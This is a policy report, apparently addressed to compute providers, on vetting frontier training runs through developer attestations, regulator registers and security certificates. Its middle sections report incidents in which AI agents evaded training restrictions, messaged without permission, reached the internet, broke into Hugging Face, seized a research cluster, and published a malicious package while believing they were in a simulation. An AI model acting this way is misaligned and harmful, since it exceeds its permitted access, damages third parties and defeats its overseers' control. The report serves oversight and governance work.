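The public can check only the clauses about publishing documents, and those that would restrain a dangerous run depend on the developer's judgments about itself. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI causes the pace of progress to double. The company revised this definition in April and again in July, and described the threshold as hard to put into practice. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if it concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and judges that it has cut important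 information from the public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of its own governance, requests one. A review requested by the Trust may be private.

Anthropic acknowledges the weakness, writing that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. The 35-second clause shows that developers can do better even without such third parties, because it gives a number that an outsider could measure in an afternoon.

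### A promise that changed after others had built on it

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months, and for laws in California, New York and the European Union that require such documents.

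On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment. It now promises to delay development in the clear-lead case described above, and also when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model has strong protections that Anthropic has not yet matched. Alongside its regular risk reports, it has public goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In April the company added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

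Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, so reaching one didn't produce the public agreement on danger that the company had hoped for. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone; RAND had described its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In comments to TIME reported by Semafor, one executive asked what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead."

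The critics' objection is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. GovAI, a research institute, found in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version of the policy still depends largely on self-reporting, and warned that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It also thought that honesty about constraints was better than promises a company would not keep.

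GovAI's last point is right but incomplete, and a provider should also prefer a short list of promises that the developer means to keep. But Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, where the old promise could have become burdensome. A provider can't rely much on a promise that the developer can withdraw on its own just before it starts to bind. Anthropic also doesn't have to give notice and may post a new version on the day it takes effect. A 90-day run that began on 1 February 2026 would have started under version 2.2 and ended under version 3.2, after three changes to the text.

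OpenAI's framework is also unsettled. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

A provider can partly address this by attaching a dated copy of the framework to the attestation and having the developer promise to follow that copy until the run ends. The objection is that fixed rules become outdated. Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history includes a review of the policy's first year, when the company finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones without first amending the policy, as the text arguably required. Neither lapse made anyone less safe. The provider should therefore fix the limits that stop a run and the duty to give notice of changes, and leave the choice of tests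 more open.

Anthropic's argument about competition also supports asking developers for this promise. If every large provider asked every developer for the same promise, no developer would be at a disadvantage for making it. This wouldn't work for developers who own their chips, unless a law covered them too.

### How far anyone can forecast

Developers are good at predicting one thing about a model before they train it, which is its *loss*, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token in a text. OpenAI reported the best-known test in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It trained small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their results:

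L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, L is the loss, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to small runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. From models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, for most of the problems in a set.

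However, loss measures how well a model predicts text, which reveals little about how dangerous it is, and no safety framework defines a threshold in terms of loss. The GPT-4 Technical Report also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI measured how accurately smaller models' results on ordinary tests predict those of larger models. He used eleven families of models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Predictions for ten times as much compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on a collection of hard tasks, and 18 points for a single task.

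The larger error matters here because frameworks cover particular abilities. Suppose a developer's limit for some dangerous task is a 70% success rate, and it expects its new model to reach 60%. An average-sized error would put the true figure at 42% or 78%, so the forecast doesn't show whether the run will cross the limit. Both studies also predate the large-scale reinforcement learning that now takes up much of training, and neither covered dangerous abilities.

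Anthropic tried to base a commitment on this sort of prediction. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests should show a model would stay below a threshold even if it grew by a factor of six. If that had worked, tests on a model of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could have covered all 7.8 × 10^26 operations of the example run, as long as training methods stayed the same. But in its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions of that kind. It dropped the number and asked its staff for informal estimates instead.

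Even after training a model, a developer may not be able to establish how risky it is. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

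OpenAI needed several weeks to classify a model it could test directly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. In those 25 days, the example cluster would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

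A provider should therefore not ask for fewer protections because a developer predicts that its model will stay below the threshold. Forecasts are still worth collecting, because after several runs the provider could see which developers predict accurately. For the current run, it is safer to ask for the protections the developer would need if its forecast were too low.

### What tests of the old model show

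If the previous model can already help a novice make a known weapon, a larger successor built in the same way very probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the knowledge. Finding a dangerous ability in the previous model is therefore fairly good evidence about its successor, but failing to find one is poor evidence, because developers train larger models to get new abilities. The tests may also have missed abilities the previous model already had. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

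A newer model, however, may behave better or worse than its predecessor. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in about 30%. A forecast based on Mythos 5 would have been too pessimistic about the newer models.

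Test results can depend more on the set-up than on the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and software that accompany the public product. A low figure measured with those protections is weak evidence about a training run, where they may be absent. A developer that includes test results in an attestation needs to state which safeguards were on.

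The usual worry about models recognising tests is that they will behave well in a test and differently in real use, but a model can also mistake real use for a test, as happened in Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious software package on the real internet, where 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic reran the episode with somewhat clearer signs that the setting was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet separate copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual pieces of the original evidence without the context.

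In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true. The 30% figure might therefore overstate how often they would take such actions in the real world. It might also be about right, if they would wrongly conclude that the real internet was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise.

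A single reassuring episode is even weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from an internal research model that had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic later reran the episode from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases.

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. So if a developer attests that its previous model passed every test, a provider learns only that the developer ran those tests and the model passed them. The attestation is still useful, mainly because a developer that had skipped or failed the tests would have to lie to make it.

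### Harm before release

The incident at OpenAI is the best argument for asking about safety before training. In May and June 2026, the company began reinforcement learning on several research models that it never meant to release. Some of the *agents* (copies of a model that carry out tasks by running software) got around their restrictions during training, exchanged messages without permission, and reached the internet. In July, during cybersecurity tests, agents based mainly on one of these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to their test problems. They also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

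Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own models had also broken into real systems during tests before release. In December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission might soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

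A promise about release would not have covered a model that OpenAI planned to keep in-house. OpenAI's framework also includes a promise about development, but it applies only to models at the Critical level. In September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had placed at that level, so the model behind the July break-in had not triggered the promise. A provider that wants protections during training has to ask for them from the first day, whatever level the developer expects the model to reach.

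An OpenAI team noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what those findings meant. An executive might have attested in good faith in June that there had been no incidents. The attestation should require the signatory to ask the teams that run training and testing, and to name those teams.

The break-ins are limited evidence because they happened in exercises that ask a model to attack computers, with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use of its models. But OpenAI saw the forbidden communication increase during a training run, which is what the provider would be hosting. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

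### A sample attestation

The sample below is for the 100,000-chip, 90-day run. A named executive would sign it before the provider hands over the cluster, and the annexes would hold the details. Several lines need a checker with inside access to the developer, and such checkers are starting to appear. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to work within the company. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes a similar division of labour in California's law, where companies design and disclose their own practices and public bodies can verify the claims. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside assessment could end up as "a checkbox exercise" unless someone has a duty to fix what the assessors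 find. The promises in the sample therefore give a limit, an action and a deadline wherever they can.

| Line | Class | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We ran the tests in Annex A on our most capable existing model, with release safeguards off, and the annex gives every result. | Past fact | An outside laboratory with access to that model |
| 2. We searched the logs in Annex B up to 1 March and asked the teams named there. We found two incidents in which a model reached a system without permission. | Past fact | An assessor with access to the logs and staff |
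| 3. The attached safety framework is our current published version and applies during training. | Present fact | Anyone |
| 4. The attached security certificate is valid and covers the systems that will hold this model's weights. | Present fact | The body that issued it |
| 5. Our training and test environments have no route to the internet. An outside tester tried to find one last week and failed. | Present fact and past fact | The tester, and the provider in part, from network traffic |
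| 6. We put the chance that this model crosses our highest hacking threshold at 35%. Annex C gives our method. | Forecast | Nobody yet; anyone who sees the final test results can score it |
| 7. The run will use at most 100,000 chips, 90 days and 7.8 × 10^26 operations. | Promise | The provider, exactly for chips and days, and as an upper bound for operations |
| 8. We will run the tests in Annex D at the points listed there and send the provider a summary within seven days. | Promise | The provider for the summary's arrival, an assessor for its accuracy |
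| 9. If a result crosses a limit in Annex D, we will stop the run within 24 hours and restart only when the assessor named there agrees. | Promise | The assessor for the result, the provider for the stop |
| 10. We will report any new incident to the provider within 72 hours, and give 14 days' notice before changing the framework. | Promise | An assessor for incidents, anyone for the framework |

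## Checking registration with a regulator

The sample attestation has no line about registration because a provider can check with the regulator instead of relying on the developer's word. The provider can understand the regulator's answer without assessing the model. How useful the answer is depends on what the developer had to file, when the filing was due, whether outsiders can look it up, and what an entry proves.

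### The European Union

The EU's AI Act ties registration to a particular model. (In the Act, "provider" means the developer, not the compute provider.) Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting from the day the model meets that condition or the day the developer knows that it will.

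The deadline here depends mainly on when the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. A customer that reserves 100,000 chips for 90 days can see long before the run starts that it will pass 10^25. According to a recital to the Act, developers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance. On that reading, the customer would have to give notice within two weeks of settling the plan, perhaps months before training starts. A developer could answer that runs often fail, so it can't know that this one will cross the threshold until it has lasted a while. It would then notify the Commission after crossing the threshold.

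Some models may never appear, because the Act leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting anything on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a provider might have found no notice for it.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for adding a model, and a model still in training may not have a public name to search for. Before a run, a copy of the notice with the Commission's acknowledgement would be more useful to a compute provider than the list. Neither the acknowledgement nor a list entry amounts to approval. An entry means the model is powerful enough to fall under the stricter duties in Article 55, which include testing, tracking serious incidents and protecting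 the weights.

A provider can more easily check whether a company has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 on how to meet the Act's duties, because the Commission publishes the signatories' names. Signatories promise to give the Commission their safety framework, and a report on each model by the time they release it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models broke into real systems during tests. Signing therefore doesn't rule out such incidents, though three companies are too few to show whether it has any effect.

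The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, make the developer restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lying to the Commission is therefore riskier than lying to a cloud firm, so a provider has good reason to ask for a copy of the notice the developer sent to the Commission rather than a new statement. The Act does not require compute providers to check any of this.

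### California

California has no register of developers or models. *California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework on their websites and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

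A provider can read the framework and the release reports, but not the internal-use summaries or incident reports, which the law exempts from public-records requests. The exemption doesn't appear to stop a developer from sharing its own copies with the provider. An upcoming training run doesn't trigger any filing requirement.

A published framework is stronger evidence now than when frameworks were voluntary. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But it can still change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A third of a 90-day training run could pass before the provider saw the change.

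A clean incident record would prove much less, even if the provider could see it. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the episode only if the models had deceived the company in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit such deception. Ziosi lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

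California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before it starts training that the law covers it, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this, both of which a compute provider would want.

### New York and Illinois

New York will have a register under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the act, including both thresholds, follows California's text. Developers must report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

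The most important provision for a compute provider is New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. This makes filing a condition of development itself, whereas most of the other duties in these state laws begin with release or an incident.

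However, the statement identifies only the company, its addresses, its owners and three contacts, and contains no safety evidence. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more or has done so in the past five years, while a public company lists only those who hold at least half. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts.

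A provider could check a customer's name against this list when it signs the contract. A match would show that the authority knows who the developer is, who owns it and whom to call. This has some value, since Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme would have required each provider to collect much the same facts itself. But the list names companies, so one entry covers all of a company's training runs for up to two years, and the office doesn't have to examine anything before it adds a name.

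A company's absence from the register is harder to interpret, because the law applies only to models that somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company whose only project is a training run in Texas may not have to register yet. A start-up with no sales is also outside the law's definition, however much it spends. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, renting the 100,000-chip cluster for 90 days would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, which several young companies could pay with investors' money.

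The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over a 90-day run that comes to $90,000, equal to 7 to 14 minutes of the cluster's rent. The attorney general may be able to add up to $1 million for a first violation, which is still less than three hours' rent. A large developer will probably file anyway, because the form is easy and the embarrassment would be worse than the fine. If one didn't, a provider could put far more pressure on it by withholding the chips than the state could with penalties.

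Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois enacted the third such state law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Developers will send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that they must report critical incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. According to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, large developers must have a disclosure statement like New York's on file from 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In spring 2027 a provider could therefore ask an Illinois filer for proof of its statement, but it would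 be too early to insist on the audit.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would create a national version of New York's register. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement filed with the Department of Commerce. The statement would have almost the same contents as New York's and would be renewed every year, and the department would publish a list of filers. The penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Over 90 days that comes to $900,000, which would pay for at most two and a half hours of the cluster's time.

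The bill defines a large developer as one that, over the past 36 months, has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. This would cover many firms that New York's revenue test excludes, though still not a start-up with no sales. Its timing is worse, because the duty would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The example run lasts 90 days, so a company that qualified by starting it could finish before its filing was due. The state laws also count a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The bill omits those words, so a lawyer could argue that the 90 days don't start until the run has passed 10^26.

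The most useful part for a provider is a power to stop a run. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Before completing that finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. These orders would bind the developer and anyone else who, "with actual notice of the order", acts in concert with the developer. A compute provider that knew of an order and kept the chips running could well be bound too, and would then face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

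But the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. A provider that relied on the public record could miss a provisional order for its entire 45 days, during which the example cluster performs about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The wording also gives providers a reason not to ask, since an order binds them only if they know about it. The bill could fix both problems by requiring the Secretary to serve every order on the firm hosting the run.

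The bill would also bar states from making "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" a condition of training, so it would probably displace the registers in New York and Illinois. A private provider could still write such conditions into its contracts, because the bill restricts only states and their subdivisions.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and lists no action after that. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee session on it in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add language on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer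 but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Suppose a provider searches all these sources on 1 March 2027, the day before it hands over the cluster.

| Where the provider looks | Established developer with large revenue | Start-up with no revenue, on its first large run |
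|---|---|---|
| European Union | Perhaps a signature on the Code of Practice, and a notice for the new model if the developer sent one early | Perhaps a notice, if the start-up plans to offer the model in the EU |
| California | A published framework and reports on earlier models | Nothing |
| New York | The company's name on the list | Nothing |
| Illinois | A statement on file, which the provider may have to ask the developer or agency about | Nothing |
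| Federal government | Nothing | Nothing |

Regulators' records contain the most about well-known developers and may contain nothing about the start-ups that providers most need information about. When a search finds nothing, the provider should ask the customer for a signed explanation of why each law doesn't apply, naming the criterion the customer doesn't meet, such as revenue or location. The provider can check some of these reasons against company accounts. If a reason is untrue, the customer has also made a false statement to a supplier, which is easier to act on than a missing entry in a register.

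### When the cloud firm would have done the reporting

The United States once came close to imposing such duties on cloud firms themselves. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers of very large models to report their training plans, how they protected their weights, and their safety-test results to the government. It also directed the U.S. Department of Commerce to write a rule for cloud firms with foreign customers. The department published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) the following January.

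A cloud firm would have had to report any known transaction with a foreign customer that could result in training a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The report would have given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected the weights and listed any breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code.

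The deadline was 15 days after the transaction, and one of the rule's examples treats a signed agreement to train a model as a reportable transaction. A contract signed in autumn for a run in spring would therefore have produced a report months before the run. If the 15 days had started with training instead, a cluster that passes 10^26 operations in under 12 days could have done so before the report was due. In another example, a run becomes reportable partway through, when changes to the training give the firm reason to believe that the model will be more capable than planned. A third example covers an American company that invests in a foreign developer by giving it computing credits.

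The cloud firm would have had to certify that its report was true, correct and complete. Each violation would have risked a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The firm knows the chips and dates from its own records, but it relies mostly on the customer for information about the customer's staff access and past breaches. The rule would therefore have given the firm a reason to verify what the customer told it, or at least to get it in writing.

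The proposal had large gaps, though. It covered only foreign customers, so a cloud firm would not have had to report an American developer's run. It left the technical threshold to later guidance. The firm could also have started a job without waiting for a reply to its report. Commerce could separately have restricted a foreign customer found to be carrying out cyberattacks, but cloud firms would have had at least 180 days to comply, enough time for two 90-day runs.

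*Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes an assessment by Tim Fist, who wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* with Heim and others. Fist thought that providers could learn a lot from billing records alone, since a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not hosting an ordinary website. He also noted that a French developer would not want an American cloud firm, often a direct competitor, to record how it trains its models. A customer rich enough for a frontier run can also afford shell companies and false papers.

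President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the main legal basis for the reports on training runs. The cloud rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce appears not to have finalized it since. Its identity checks also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so Commerce could in principle revive them.

### Chips that depend on the customer's nationality

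A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ties access to chips more directly to a customer's legal status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before the rule, Chinese developers could rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully import.

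The rule establishes that a government can make the supply of computing power depend on a fact about the customer, and that the industry must find out that fact before doing business. It does not concern safety frameworks, and it is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

A customer's nationality is easier to use than its safety because it exists before the contract, seldom changes, and leaves traces in company registries that the customer doesn't control. Fist's warning about shell companies still applies, since a determined customer may hide its ownership. The ownership lists in New York's disclosure statements could help, but the published list need only contain developers' names. A developer trying to hide its nationality is also unlikely to file.

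### App stores that ask for a filing

China already makes private intermediaries check filings with a regulator. Its rules on *deep synthesis* (software that generates text, images, sound or video) have applied since January 2023. Article 13 requires app stores to check that such an app has completed its security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Measures from August 2023 require generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of services that have filed. In 2024 it told operators to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

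In the summer of 2023, Apple removed a number of chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told their developers that such services needed a permit. An app store operator needs to know only that the law requires a filing and where to confirm it, so Apple didn't have to decide whether any chatbot was dangerous. Heim and colleagues want the same division of labour for compute providers.

A Chinese filing proves more than a New York one because officials assess the service before they accept the filing. They mainly assess whether a chatbot produces content that the government prohibits, so the filing is weak evidence about hacking or biological weapons. The assessment also takes place when a service reaches the public, long after training. An app that displays a registration number doesn't prove that it runs on the model registered under that number. A compute provider would face the same problem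 if a customer showed it a genuine registration for one model and then trained another.

### What a usable register would contain

The best argument against relying on any of these registers is that registering does not mean being approved. A reckless developer can complete the form as easily as a careful one, so a busy provider may be falsely reassured to see that a customer is registered.

Registry entries are still worth having if they are labeled honestly, because looking up a name takes almost no effort and a false filing is a specific act that the authorities can punish. But a provider needs information about a particular run, and can currently look up at most a company or a finished model. The table gives a possible entry for the example run.

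| Field | Entry | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 2027-014 | A developer uses one registration for several runs |
| Developer and ultimate owner | Legal names, checked against company records | A subsidiary or shell company rents the chips |
| Hosts and limits | Two named providers; 100,000 chips in total; 90 days; 7.8 × 10^26 operations | A developer splits a run so that each provider sees only a part |
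| Status | "Filed, not examined" | A provider mistakes a receipt for approval |
| Dates | Filed 10 January; planned start 2 March; expires 31 May | A provider accepts an old filing, or one made after the start |
| Suspension or revocation | None; the authority alerts both hosts the same day | A provider keeps serving a run that the authority has stopped |

The run number is the most useful part of the registration. If every host has to quote it, the authority can add up the chips a run uses across providers, which no single provider can do. The authority can also link later events to the right run, so that if a model is suspended, a cloud firm knows which of the customer's jobs to stop. A developer that adds a long round of reinforcement learning to an old model would open a new entry that refers to the earlier one.

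The status field needs more than two values. With "filed", "under examination", "examined", "suspended" and "withdrawn", a provider could see how much the regulator has done. A regulator that never examined filings would have to leave every entry at "filed", and the embarrassment would give it a reason to start examining them.

Developers could reasonably object that such a register would show competitors when they are training and on what scale, which are among the things they guard most closely. The public page could therefore show only the developer's name and how many current filings it has. Providers named in an entry could see the rest by entering the run number, which the developer would give them with the contract. If a provider entered a number that didn't exist, the authority would learn that the developer may have given a false one.

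Running the register would not take a large agency. Epoch AI projects a cumulative total of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, counted over several years. Even if developers also carried out several unreleased runs for each of these models, the authority would handle at most a few new entries a week. Sending suspension notices quickly and to the right people would be harder, and would require staff on call at night.

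New York could build much of this without new legislation. Section 1428 lets its office prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The office could plausibly ask for a list of planned runs and their hosts, although a developer might argue in court that the law covers only information about the company. The federal bill has no equivalent phrase in its list of contents. If Congress passed it unchanged, a national register of company names could replace a state register that New York could otherwise have expanded.

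Until an authority issues run numbers, a provider can use its contract to create a substitute. It can ask for a copy of each notice the developer has sent to a regulator about the planned model, with the regulator's acknowledgement and the date. The developer can mark the copy with the provider's reference number for the reservation and promise to forward any reply, suspension or withdrawal within a day. The provider should confirm the acknowledgement directly with the regulator, because a receipt is much easier to forge than an entry on a government website.

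## Reading security certificates

In line 4 of the sample attestation, the developer states that its security certificate is valid and covers the systems that will hold the new model's weights. The compute provider can check that the certificate is valid with one call to the issuer. Checking coverage takes longer, because a company chooses which systems the auditor examines and usually chooses the ones its paying customers worry about.

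### What the common certificates examine

Auditors assess *controls*, which are specific safeguards, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of weights. A developer's file is likely to contain one or more of these documents.

| Document | What the assessor examines | Who issues it | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the design of the company's controls was suitable on one date | An accounting firm | It describes a single day | Whether the controls worked over time |
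| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls also worked over a period, usually three to twelve months | An accounting firm | No formal expiry, but customers expect a new one each year | Everything outside the system the company described |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a functioning process for finding and managing security risks | A certification body, normally with accreditation from a national authority | Three years, with yearly check-up audits | Any fixed level of protection |
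| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a similar process for managing AI, including risk and impact assessments | A certification body | Three years, with yearly check-up audits | Whether a given model is safe, or its weights secure |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's controls at a Low, Moderate or High level | A federal agency or the FedRAMP programme, after an outside assessment | As long as the firm keeps up its regular reports and yearly assessment | Everything outside the service the government buys |

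Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is a report containing an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add other subjects such as confidentiality or privacy. The company also chooses its own controls to meet the criteria, so two developers with equally clean reports may protect their weights very differently. A developer that sends only a logo or a summary leaves out the most useful pages, where the auditor lists each test and any exceptions, for instance that three of 25 former employees still had working accounts a week after leaving.

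A Type I report is much weaker than a Type II, because a safeguard can appear well designed and still fail for months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier does not guard model weights, but an auditor who reviewed its design on a single day could easily have missed the gap. A Type II auditor would have had a better chance of finding it, but could also have missed it because auditors usually test samples.

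ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company leave out reference controls that it considers irrelevant, as long as it gives its reasons in a Statement of Applicability. The certificate is often only a page or two long, so the provider should ask for the statement as well. ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest of these documents to misread because it has "artificial intelligence" in its title. A certificate shows that the company assigns responsibilities and assesses the effects of its AI systems, but the auditor doesn't test whether a model can help build a weapon.

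FedRAMP is the most demanding, with about 400 controls at the High level. But large cloud firms often run a separate region for government customers, and a FedRAMP authorisation for that region is little evidence of how secure a commercial cluster elsewhere is. A developer may also advertise that its model is available within another firm's authorised service, but the authorisation belongs to that firm.

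### Reading the scope statement

Suppose the customer for the example run sends a SOC 2 Type II report with this invented but fairly typical description:

> This description covers the production systems supporting the Company's assistant and API from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. It excludes controls at the Company's cloud hosting providers.

"Production systems" are those that serve finished models to customers. The term probably doesn't cover the training cluster or the accounts of researchers who can open a checkpoint. The report may accurately describe how the company protects customers' conversations and still be almost useless for this run.

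The dates are also a problem. If the provider hands over the cluster on 2 March 2027, the audit period will have ended 153 days earlier, and 243 days before the run ends. Companies commonly cover such gaps with a *bridge letter*, in which management states that nothing important has changed. The provider should file this letter as a self-attestation. In this industry, information can become dated within about a month. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that a report published in August 2026 with a cut-off of 15 July already seemed rather dated.

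A cluster that opened in January 2027 can't appear in a report on the year to September 2026. A Type II audit of the new cluster would need about three months of operation, and the 90-day run would be over by then. The best a provider can get before handover is a Type I report on the new cluster, together with a Type II report showing that the same company kept similar controls working elsewhere. It could then ask for the Type II audit to cover the run, which would help with the next contract.

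Copies of the weights may also exist outside the cluster, where a certificate for the data centre doesn't cover them. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move the weights into data centres.

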